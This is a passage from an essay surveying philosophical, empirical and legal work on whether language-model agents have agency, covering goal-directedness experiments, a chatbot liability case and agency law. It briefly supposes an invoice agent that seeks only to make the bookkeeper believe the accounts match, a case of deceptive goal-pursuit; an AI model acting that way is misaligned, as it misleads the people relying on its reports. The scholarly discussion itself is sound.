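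A stranger consequence is that a mail filter that learns its user's preferences is an agent for a user who can't inspect its code, but not for a programmer who can. Floridi denies that this makes agency arbitrary, since some levels of abstraction serve a given purpose better than others. That is reasonable if the purpose is to decide which systems to monitor or switch off, but less satisfying if it is to learn whether the filter has reasons for what it does, because that shouldn't depend on who has read the code. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, used the same levels to show differences between human moral agents and computers. Johnson, whose criticism Popa largely shares, objected that Floridi and Sanders had chosen a level that leaves out the designers and the social setting.

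### Can people delegate judgement to something that has none?

Some tasks seem to demand more of a delegate than relaying mail does. If a writer tells her literary agent to accept any offer he thinks is good, she is asking him to use his judgement, and it is natural to think that only something able to judge could take on the task. Some roles do have requirements like this. For example, nobody can be a widow without having been married. If a delegate with discretion must be able to judge, then a program with discretion must be able to judge too.

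However, people can hand a decision over to something that doesn't weigh reasons. Two friends who can't agree on a restaurant may toss a coin and accept the result. The seller on Kasbah let her program decide whether to take $11 for her CD, and it only had to compare the offer with its asking price that week. Arrangements like these work as long as something produces an outcome and people accept it. If a bookkeeper tells a language-model agent to use its judgement about which suppliers to chase, her instruction shows that she expects it to have judgement, and she could be wrong.

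A coin does no better than chance. If the agent chose as well as an experienced bookkeeper over hundreds of difficult cases, it would be much more plausible that it was exercising judgement. But the evidence would then be the quality of its choices, and that evidence would be just as strong if the agent had made the same choices in a test, with made-up suppliers and nobody relying on the results.

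### Agency as a social relation

All these replies assume that agency is a capacity that a thing either has or lacks, however others treat it. Timaite and Castelle reject this in *Agents without Agency* (2025). Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and that it makes no sense apart from accountability. They adopt an account by the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman in which agency has two main dimensions. Flexibility consists of controlling one's behaviour, designing it to accomplish something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others may praise or blame the behaviour, and may regard it as something one had a right or duty to do.

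Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of agents from the 1990s, including Franklin and Graesser's. All six covered some part of flexibility, but only one, by the AI researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any element of accountability. In his account, an agent that has benefited from another's actions may be expected to return the favour.

Even if agency is a relation between an individual and others, the relation between a delegate and a principal need not be an instance of it. Timaite and Castelle distinguish the two in a footnote. The relation between principal and agent presupposes that one party has delegated something to the other, whereas they are interested in the more general question of when people treat something as answerable for what it does. They find much talk of "agents" in current AI but little agency in their sense. As a test, they ask whether users would blame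 an AI agent for a failure, consider it truly answerable for its actions, or give it a gift and expect something in return. The transfer agent fails this test, because if the woman's email disappears, she complains to her provider and doesn't hold the program answerable.

A drawback of Timaite and Castelle's account is that it leaves little room for people to be wrong about agency. They mention a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others didn't. If agency consists in people attributing it, neither group was mistaken. Suppose a town started fining its traffic lights and demanding explanations from them. Most of us would say that the lights still weren't agents and that the town had misunderstood them.

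Timaite and Castelle themselves worry that companies will encourage talk of agency in order to shift blame from themselves to their software. They can object that this would be unjust. It would be simpler to object that the software isn't the kind of thing that can take the blame, but for that they would have to say something about the software itself, apart from how people treat it. (Who should be liable when it causes harm is a further question.)

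### Delegates who do have agency

Doing only what its user wants does not rule out a program's being an agent, though people sometimes argue that it does. The lawyer who sues over the hedge is doing what her client wants, and she has agency. So does Anscombe's man at the pump, who says that he is only doing his job.

A fact supports a hypothesis only if we would expect it more if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. An administrator who needs a program to relay mail will install one that does it reliably, whether or not it has reasons of its own. Learning that a program works for somebody should therefore not change our opinion about whether it has agency. A bookkeeper with a human clerk and a language-model agent might give both the same invoices and instructions. She has no doubt that the clerk has agency, but she doesn't believe this because he works for her.

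## Whether language-model agents have agency

To find out whether her language-model agent has agency, the bookkeeper has to look at what it does and how. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung names five things to look for. He calls them dimensions because a system can have more or less of each, and can rank higher than another system on some and lower on others.

The most basic is goal-directedness. A system has a little of it if it seeks certain states in many different situations and restores them when something disturbs them, and if ascribing the goal helps people predict what it does. Bacteria and chess programs qualify. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking any state. A system has more goal-directedness if it chooses actions by working out where they would lead, rather than just repeating what worked before. Psychologists can test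 for this difference by teaching a rat to press a lever for a treat and then making the treat unappealing to it. The rat soon stops pressing if it was doing so to get the treat, but carries on if it was pressing out of habit.

For Dung, autonomy means starting to act without someone else's prompting and, at a higher level, relying more on what one has learnt than on what a designer built in. Efficacy means affecting the world without needing someone else to step in. Planning means making decisions that depend on one another over a long period, having learnt that one result is useful for getting another. The most demanding dimension is acting for reasons. Dung thinks a system would meet it by having beliefs and being able to consider its reasons as reasons, then accept or reject them, but he leaves open whether something less would be enough.

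None of the five requires consciousness. But he holds that a system without even minimal goal-directedness isn't an agent at all, and gives the example of a robot that picks its movements at random.

A company might run a script that copies its files to a second disk every night at 2 a.m., and a language-model agent that reconciles its invoices.

| Dimension | Backup script | Language-model agent |
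|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Almost none: it runs the same commands whether or not they produce a good copy | At least minimal: if one search finds nothing, it tries another |
| Autonomy | Starts on a timer and learns nothing | Starts on a prompt or a timer; learnt a great deal in training, but keeps little from one run to the next |
| Direct effect on the world | Changes files without help | Changes the ledger, though the bookkeeper approves some steps |
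| Planning | None, since the programmer fixed the steps | Makes and revises plans of many steps |
| Acting for reasons | No | Disputed |

*The verdicts apply Dung's criteria; he does not discuss these two systems.*

Dung wrote that language models without additions lacked both autonomy and efficacy, since they waited for prompts and only produced text for people to act on. Models with tools do have efficacy, because a correction they make in the ledger takes effect whether or not anybody reads what they wrote. Tools have added less autonomy. If autonomy only means starting by itself, the agent is at least as autonomous as the script, because a timer can start either one, but it seems odd that a timer should make anything more of an agent.

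The important disagreements are about goals and reasons. A sceptic will say that a language-model agent only appears to have a goal, and that a well-written script can appear to have one too.

### If the tool did the opposite

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test for agency in *Discovering Agents*. Under this test, an agent is a system that would change how it behaves if its actions had different effects. A rock may fit a pipe well enough to stop the water, but it is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

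Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, the chance is only 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters put the cheese on the right just one time in ten. Heading left then gives the mouse a chance of 0.70. Heading left would also be better if they left the cheese alone but made the ice so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way three times out of four. If they made both changes, it should go right again. A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had enough trials to notice what has changed, will adjust each time. A mouse with a mere habit of turning right won't.

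Kenton and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, an algorithm can infer from experiments like these which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for. The experimenters don't need to know in advance that the mouse likes cheese.

Suppose somebody wires a heater backwards, so that it cools the room. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the heater on and leaves it on, even as the room gets colder. The thermostat fails the test, but its designers would have passed, because they would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

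The backup script fails in the same way. If an update reverses the direction of the copy command, the script will overwrite the day's work with yesterday's files. Again, only a person adapts, when the programmer hears about the problem and fixes it.

Suppose a tool that used to add an amount to a supplier's balance now subtracts it, and the bookkeeper mentions this in her prompt. A current language-model agent that needs to add £20 will very probably enter minus 20 or look for another tool, although nobody wrote a rule for this case or changed the program. In a blog post on agency and causation, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues place language models on the highest of Dennett's four levels, which is for creatures that can learn from others as well as through evolution, experience or planning. Their reason is that people can teach a model some things in the prompt.

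The agent's task is harder if nobody mentions the change and it has to detect the lower balance itself. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) concerns small language models that repeat a call just after being shown that it failed. The experiments used a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and the like, and a programming environment in which the error message quotes the faulty line. A model that makes the same call again after such a message behaves much like the thermostat. This may be less of a problem for the larger models that companies use for bookkeeping.

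### Adapting in training and in use

A strict reader of the test could object that even the agent that enters minus 20 hasn't adapted. Kenton and colleagues say that a program trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent after training, because its policy, the rule for what it does in each situation, no longer changes. They consider the training process the agent, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. A language model's internal settings also normally stay fixed during use, so it turns records into outputs the same way before and after the bookkeeper's warning, which only adds to the record.

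But one could describe a human clerk the same way. When the bookkeeper tells him that the tool works in reverse, he may still be following one fixed rule, "do whatever works, given what I've heard", with only the input changed. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because it is easy to tell them about such changes in ordinary language. If being told is enough for the clerk, the same should hold for the language-model agent.

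By this reasoning, a thermostat with a switch marked "heater reversed" would also pass, because its designers foresaw that one change and provided for it. Passing once is therefore weak evidence, and it matters how many different changes a system can cope with, especially ones that nobody foresaw. In their blog post, MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and suggest measuring how quickly, how well and to how many changes a system adapts. The invoice agent would do far better than this thermostat, but worse than the clerk in one respect, because he will remember next month that the tool is reversed, while the agent will need a note or another reminder.

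The test is also awkward to apply to text. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, point out that a language-model agent has no fixed list of possible actions, and that its actions are often only implicit in what it writes. After the warning, the agent might explain itself in different words and still enter plus 20. Comparing the two outputs word by word would suggest a big change in behaviour even though nothing important had changed. Pona and colleagues therefore compare general features of what the agent does.

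### Putting a number on it

The causal test, as Kenton and colleagues first stated it, gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead treats goal-directedness as a quantity, drawing on Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behavior.

They use another mouse, which doesn't slip. Getting the cheese is worth 1 to it and missing the cheese is worth −1. One hypothesis is that the mouse moves at random. The rival hypothesis is that it pursues the cheese with some degree of competence, β, and so makes the right move with probability

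P = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

If β is zero, this is one half, and as β grows it approaches 1. Suppose that the mouse actually goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The measure uses whichever β predicts the mouse best, which here is the one that makes P equal to 0.8. Each hypothesis then gets a score, the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did:

pursuing the cheese: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

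moving at random: ln 0.5 = −0.69

The difference, 0.19, measures how goal-directed the mouse is towards the cheese. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always fled from it would score the same, because its behaviour is no more accidental. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

A thermostat with a normal heater gets the maximum score on this measure because it always does what something that wanted a warm room would do. Yet it fails the causal test. The measure is based on how a system behaves under actual conditions, and under those conditions a device built to serve a goal can behave just like one that pursues it. The causal test seems the better guide to agency.

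Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They think a score only shows how well somebody's model fits a system. A mouse in a maze may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and each goal may predict the same path. If the mouse meets another mouse, its best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects of it, and the calculations quickly become too complex to manage.

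A score is always relative to a stated goal, but experimenters can often separate two candidate goals by changing the situation. An agent that wants the invoices to match and one that wants the bookkeeper to *believe* they match will behave alike until there is a mismatch she would never notice. No experiment can settle some questions, such as whether a mouse that has only ever encountered cheddar wants cheddar in particular or cheese in general. Such questions also arise about people's desires, and we don't usually conclude that people have none.

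### Towers of blocks

If a model fails at a task, it may lack the ability, or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result the model is capable of − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. A tower of two random blocks would average 15 centimetres, the model could average 17 given how well it measures blocks, and its towers average 16.5. It gains 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over random choice, so its score is 0.75.

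They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in simulated worlds with three to five blocks, running each model 30 times on every task. To measure each model's abilities, they first gave it the parts of a task separately. One part was to estimate a block's height from measurements with a typical error of 10 percent, with no limit on the number of measurements. In the larger tasks, the model had to use such estimates to build a tall tower, or two towers of equal height. In some tasks, one action in five went wrong at random, and one in five replies from the simulated world included an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

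No model was fully goal-directed on the tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured each block fewer times when finding the height was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked roughly the same across tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

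All eight models are old, and current ones may score quite differently. A low score would not show that a model lacks agency. A bored clerk who checks each invoice only once would also score badly, and he is an agent. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring may be pursuing a different goal. A high score would not show agency either, since the backup script would get a perfect score for copying files because it always does everything it can.

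### A map of the maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both a model's behaviour and its internal representations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move step by step towards a goal square in mazes of between 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 squares, with the whole maze given as text. The model made more mistakes in bigger mazes and in those with more walls, but rotating a maze, mirroring it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

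The model did less well when a maze had a useless key and no door. It picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves went towards it. In another set of mazes, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3 percent of runs and reached the goal in 71.4 percent, compared with 75.5 percent in the same mazes without the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from texts about games.

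The researchers then trained a small neural network to identify what was in each square of the maze from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The network got around 70 percent of the squares right. The resulting map was imprecise, but on average it placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions. On average, 58 percent of the model's wrong moves in the real maze were right according to this map, as when a person takes a wrong turn because her map is inaccurate. A second network predicted the model's next move from its activity after reasoning in 66 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent by guessing. From the activity before reasoning, it predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent by guessing.

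This is some of the best evidence so far that a language model has something like beliefs about its surroundings. The standard theory of action also requires that such states cause the behaviour. Arghal and colleagues tried to check this by replacing some of the model's internal activity with activity from a version of the maze in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. When they did this in single layers, at the points where they had read the map, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, either where the model processes the text of the maze or just before it answers. But replacing everything the model has made of the text comes close to giving it a different maze to read. The model does contain a map of the maze, but nobody has yet shown that it uses the map to choose its moves.

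### Is there one thing that acts?

Arguments against agency often start from how language models work. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, stay the same thing during a run, be recognisable from one run to the next, and not contradict itself. They think language models undermine all four conditions. A model retains nothing between calls, and its outputs are partly random and can change greatly with a small change of wording. Its only contact with the world is through text.

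Giving the model a memory doesn't solve the problem, they say, because "Memory is just another form of context." A memory adds to what the model reads, but the model can still write something that contradicts it. If two agents run on the same model and share part of a memory store, it is unclear whether they are really two agents.

One could reply that the agent is the whole arrangement of model, program and record, which does last for the length of a run. Perrier and Bennett would point out that its continuity then depends on whoever trims or edits the record, whereas nobody can rearrange the clerk's memories. But a man with severe amnesia who relies on a notebook, from which his wife could tear pages at any time, still acts intentionally when he makes himself a cup of tea. An unstable identity seems to hinder keeping promises and following long-term plans more than it hinders acting at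 all. Perrier and Bennett think that how much these instabilities matter is largely an empirical question, and they want developers to measure them before and during use.

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Maud van Lier argues that AI researchers should reserve "agent" for beings that have some things "up to" them. An animal has to eat, but when it eats and how it gets to the food are up to the animal. Such a being behaves in stable patterns that come from the kind of thing it is, its history and its surroundings, but it can always depart from them. Van Lier calls this "indeterminate determinability", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl.

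Van Lier argued in 2023 that chatbots produced meaningful texts only together with users who wrote the prompts and corrected the results. The agent, if there was one, consisted of the chatbot and the user. This fits current systems less well, since the invoice agent may take dozens of steps after a single instruction. Her discussion of the model by itself consists mostly of questions: whether it can decline to respond, whether its training amounts to a personal history, and whether it can settle anything without a prompt.

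A current agent can certainly refuse a task or stop early. Whether it *settles* what to do is less clear. Suppose the bookkeeper runs the same task a hundred times, and the agent starts with the mailbox in sixty runs and the ledger in forty. Its behaviour follows a pattern and departs from it, but the departures come from a random number generator, and a loaded die does the same. (Perhaps a person who doesn't mind which way she walks to work is not so different.)

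Another doubt is that language models only play roles. A model learns from text by countless people, and can continue a letter from an angry landlord as readily as one from a grateful tenant. Developers then train it to write in the role of a helpful assistant. On this view, when the assistant writes "I want to get these invoices right", the model wants this no more than a novelist wants what her characters want. The model's pursuit of useless keys in the mazes fits this view rather well, since it seems to have gone after them because characters in stories and games do.

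Yet an agent with tools does more than write lines for a character. A model playing a bookkeeper's assistant changes the actual ledger, whereas an actor playing a poisoner doesn't kill anybody. A confidence trickster who poses as a doctor and writes prescriptions also does something real while playing a part. But he has his own reasons for playing it, and the sceptic doubts that there is anyone behind the assistant. It might still be right to ascribe goals to the character rather than the model, and the blog post by MacDermott and colleagues lists "LLM simulacra", the characters that language models produce, among its examples of agents.

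### Beliefs in plain text

Some philosophers who think these systems have beliefs and plans look for them in the text an agent stores rather than in the model's internal activity. Suppose the invoice agent saves a note after the broken crate incident: "This supplier deducts breakages and confirms by email. Check the mailbox before reporting a short payment." In November it reads the note, finds another email confirming a deduction, and corrects the balance.

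The note does much of what a belief does. It is about a particular supplier, it came from evidence, and the agent can revise it if the supplier changes its practice. The agent could also use it for different purposes, such as forecasting next year's costs or drafting a complaint about the packaging. Dung's conditions for belief include this kind of flexibility. The BELIEFS table in Shoham's airline program was much less flexible, because only two rules ever used it.

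Perrier and Bennett would call the note more context. They also say that an agent's "mental state" is just something people infer from the record of its outputs, and warn against assuming that the reasoning a model writes down mirrors how it reached its answer. The warning is fair, because a person can write resolutions to give up smoking without intending to stop. The text is evidence of what the agent intends only if the agent's behaviour depends on it. That is much easier to check than whether a model uses an internal map to choose its actions. The bookkeeper can change the note to say that the supplier confirms breakages by post, and see whether the agent stops searching the mailbox and asks for the letters.

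Chai and Railton (2025) are more willing to grant agency in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper they updated in July 2026, because they don't think agency has to be all or nothing. They list seven capacities: representing one's surroundings and oneself, having goals, forming expectations about the value of different actions, choosing among them, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from mistaken expectations, and doing all this more or less independently. Each system has its own profile of these capacities. The larva of a sponge can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and checks for dust also has a limited profile. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we remember how limited they are. A grain of sand in a current may follow the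 same path as the larva, but nothing in the grain organises its movement around a task.

Chai and Railton place current AI agents well above the vacuum cleaner in agency. An agent asked to buy a cinema ticket might check the listings, read reviews and consider what its user has liked before, all without being told to. They also mention newer methods that let a model keep adjusting itself during use, which would weaken the objection that it learns only in training. But they say that people still set most of these systems' goals, and that chatbots lack a unified self and merely simulate traits such as being supportive.

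Chai and Railton's list of capacities makes it easy to say what a system can and can't do. It is less helpful for deciding whether a program acts for reasons, because they describe the capacities by what they enable a system to do. A sceptic can grant that a program has every capacity on the list and still maintain that it is only simulating.

### What the disagreement is about

In May 2026 the Canadian research consortium IVADO held a symposium on whether philosophers and AI researchers mean the same thing by "agency". Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports that the speakers did not divide neatly into computer scientists who call language-model systems agents and philosophers who object.

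Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, treated agency as a matter of degree. She proposed judging it by observable signs, such as long-term planning and direct impact on the world, and said the forms of agency that matter for safety don't require consciousness. The computer scientist Audrey Durand was more worried that words like "wanting" and "deciding" lead people to assume that AI systems work as humans do.

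The philosophers disagreed among themselves at least as much. Dominic Martin, an ethicist, suggested that the threshold for agency may be lower than people assume, because a system needs only to represent the world, have something like goals and act on both. Jeff Sebo distinguished minimal, intentional and rational agency and advised asking which matters for a given question. He also warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, whose biology and upbringing shape them too. Anandi Hattiangadi replied to such arguments, in effect, that resemblance to humans doesn't prove agency. She said that language models are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in text and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Xabier Barandiaran, who helped develop the account of minimal agency, described current AI as intelligence without agency, because nothing matters to it and it doesn't maintain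 itself.

Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how professionals work with AI, went furthest by arguing that neither a system's behaviour nor its inner workings could establish agency. Her reason was that living things have a source of purpose within them, while artefacts get theirs from outside. If she is right, the evidence from the mazes, the blocks and the edited notes is irrelevant. Dung gives a good reason to resist her view. An account that excludes artefacts from the start would have to deny agency even to a machine that worked exactly as a human being does, which is hard to believe.

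The speakers differed less about what language-model agents can do than about which facts determine whether they have agency. Maharaj and Martin would look at what a system does and what enables it to do so, Barandiaran at whether it keeps itself going, and Korosec-Serfaty at where its purposes come from. More capable models won't resolve these differences, although better experiments might reduce the disagreement between Martin and Hattiangadi about whether language models have goals and beliefs.

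### Account by account

| Account | Does a current language-model agent meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Making something happen | Yes | It changes the ledger |
| Dung's minimal goal-directedness | Yes | When one way to a result fails, it tries others |
| The causal test | Largely | It adjusts to many changes that people tell it about, but less reliably to those it has to notice |
| Minimal agency | No | It doesn't build or maintain itself, and its survival doesn't depend on the invoices |
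| Van Lier's account | Undecided | It is unclear whether the agent settles what it does, or its training and chance do |
| The standard theory | Undecided | It depends on what beliefs are, and on whether the states researchers have found cause the behaviour |
| Frankfurt on persons | No good evidence | It can write about its motives, but nobody has shown that it cares which of them prevail |
| Bratman on self-governance | Not in typical use | Its long-term policies are mostly the company's standing instructions |

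*The verdicts apply each account to the invoice agent; most of the philosophers named have not discussed such a system.*

Whether these agents meet the standard theory matters most, because most philosophers take agency to mean intentional action. Dennett holds that a believer is anything whose behavior we can predict reliably and in great detail by ascribing beliefs to it. Someone who agrees should probably accept that the better agents already act intentionally. A bookkeeper who knows what her agent has read and what she asked for can predict much of what it will do, even in situations that neither she nor its developers planned for. Ascribing beliefs to the airline program or the thermostat never let anyone predict nearly as wide a range of behavior.

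Someone who thinks that beliefs must be inner states with the right causal role has less evidence that language-model agents have them. A useful experiment would change one thing in an agent's records and see how much of its behaviour changes as a result. If its notes said that a supplier had gone bankrupt, an agent that understood the word as a clerk does would stop chasing the missing £20, hold back the next payment, warn whoever orders the crates and look for another supplier. An agent that only stopped chasing the £20 would have something much more limited than the clerk's belief.

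## What the answer changes for legal responsibility, risk and moral status

Disputes about legal responsibility, risk and moral status all use the word "agent", but they depend on different facts about a program. If a wholesaler's language-model agent orders the wrong crates, a court can decide who pays for them without a theory of belief. People who fear that AI systems will take control from us have a different reason to ask whether the systems are agents, and so do people who think it might be possible to wrong an AI system.

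### What makes a legal agent

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the usual American definition. A legal agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, shows that she wants another to act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent owes the principal loyalty. If a woman asks a friend to sell her car and he accepts, he becomes her agent, even if neither of them uses the word. A sale within the limits she set will bind her, and he may not secretly buy the car himself at a low price.

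The principal doesn't have to spell out every step. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a manager who, at 3 p.m., hands her assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. She picks up the phone before he can ask anything. He sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the post office $75. He probably has the authority to do this, because the job is urgent and he can reasonably believe she would approve.

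So the legal test depends partly on what the assistant believed. He also had to agree to the job, and he would have been disloyal if he had picked FedEx because his brother earned a commission there. Human delegates can meet these conditions because they are agents in the actor sense. (A company can be a legal agent too, but people do its agreeing and believing.)

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the judge Lord Herschell, who complained in 1897 that "No word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent.'" A comment in the *Restatement* says that a program can't be a principal or an agent at common law, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

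Kolt describes the *Restatement*'s position as the apparent consensus, but notes that the words "at present" allow for a different rule later. He also notes that the comment cites only one article in support, although other scholars had already argued the opposite. One of them proposed in 1997 that if a company uses a computer as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike.

### Contracts that nobody has read

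The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999) seems to contradict this, because it defines the term "electronic agent". The Act is a model law for the American states, and every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. An electronic agent is a program or other automated means that somebody uses to start an action, or to respond to electronic records, without a person reviewing what it does.

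The drafters give the example of a car maker whose computer orders parts from a supplier when certain conditions hold. The supplier's computer checks the order against its own conditions, confirms it and arranges the shipment. The companies then have a contract, though nobody at either one has looked at the order. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, that state's version of the rule, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or what terms they had reached. The seller who let her Kasbah program accept $9 for a CD would presumably have to honour a deal like that today, provided she had agreed to do business electronically, which her conduct could show.

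The drafters were clear that none of this gives the program a status of its own. In their official comments, they call an electronic agent a tool and say that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". The *Restatement* would probably agree. An electronic agent is a delegate that can bind its user, but it has not consented to anything and owes no loyalty.

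The drafters' conclusion is more secure than their reason for it. Employers are generally liable for what their employees do in the course of their work, even though employees have wills of their own. So even if someone proved that a purchasing program had a will of its own, the company that put it to work and profited from it would not obviously escape liability.

The drafters also foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", by learning from experience and devising new instructions for themselves. They left it to the courts to interpret the definition if that happened. A language-model agent that chooses its own steps may well be what they had in mind, but a court could enforce the orders it places under the existing rule. Mistakes are harder to resolve, because the Act mostly leaves their consequences to the general law. If the agent orders 4,000 crates instead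 of 400, whether the supplier knew something had gone wrong might matter more than anything about the agent's mind.

### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. He took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

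In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the tribunal wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Sookman, 2024). The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

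Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the tribunal had to find that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it negligently gave him untrue or misleading information through the chatbot, and that he lost money by relying on that information. None of these findings concerns the chatbot's intentions. The airline was negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot Not Me* adds that the tribunal did not expect customers to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $812.02.

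Air Canada's argument is hard to understand even if the chatbot was an agent in some sense. If a human employee had given Moffatt the same advice over the phone, the airline would very probably have had to pay too. To avoid liability, it needed the chatbot to be more independent of the company than its own staff. The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and it apparently heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked, but it is hard to think of anything about the program's workings that should have changed the result.

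### Who enters the shop?

Shopping agents raise a question about access. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can buy things on Amazon for its user. The two companies began fighting publicly over this in November 2025, according to Campbell's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026). Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocked the tool while the lawsuit went on.

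On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). They reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The court also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

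MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September. But the ruling concerned who would probably win, and Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) reports that the lawsuit continues.

"Accesses" is ambiguous in much the same way as "acts". If a woman sends her assistant to buy a kettle, only he goes into the shop. If she orders the kettle through an ordinary browser, most people would say she has visited the shop's website herself. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Comet is like the browser, and that seems right when she asks for one particular kettle. It's less obvious when she asks an agent to furnish a kitchen and it visits forty shops she has never heard of. But she still started the search, and a court could reasonably give that more weight than who chose the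 shops.

In Moffatt's case the responsible party was the company that provided the program, while in Amazon's it was the person who used it. Both decisions attributed the program's actions to somebody who could answer for them, and neither depended on the program having agency.

### Borrowing the rules without the status

Some scholars want to use agency law to think about AI agents without claiming that they are legal agents. Kolt says he isn't concerned with what philosophers mean by agency. He imagines a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to turn this into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any website, when it must check with her, and whether it may hand part of the job to another agent. Lawyers have long worked on such questions about human delegates, and economists have studied how delegates exploit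 knowing more than their principals.

The traditional remedies may not work on AI agents, however. A principal can offer a human agent a bonus, watch what he does or sue him. Kolt doubts that financial rewards would change how an AI agent pursues a goal, and it may work too fast for anybody to watch. It is also unclear how to fine it. He therefore wants AI agents to carry identifiers and keep logs, and rules that divide liability among the agents' designers, operators and users.

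Agency law could even make things worse if courts applied it naively. Kolt quotes a warning that a person's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control she has over it, so operators could reduce their liability by controlling their programs less. Kolt also quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who says that a principal isn't liable for what an agent does beyond its authority. The injured person can still sue a human agent, but might have nobody to sue if the agent is a program.

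Kolt doesn't entirely avoid the other sense of "agent". A few pages after setting philosophy aside, he writes that AI agents are "not mere tools, but actors". He means that they have autonomy of execution, because they carry out tasks as well as produce text, but a company could also quote the sentence as an excuse.

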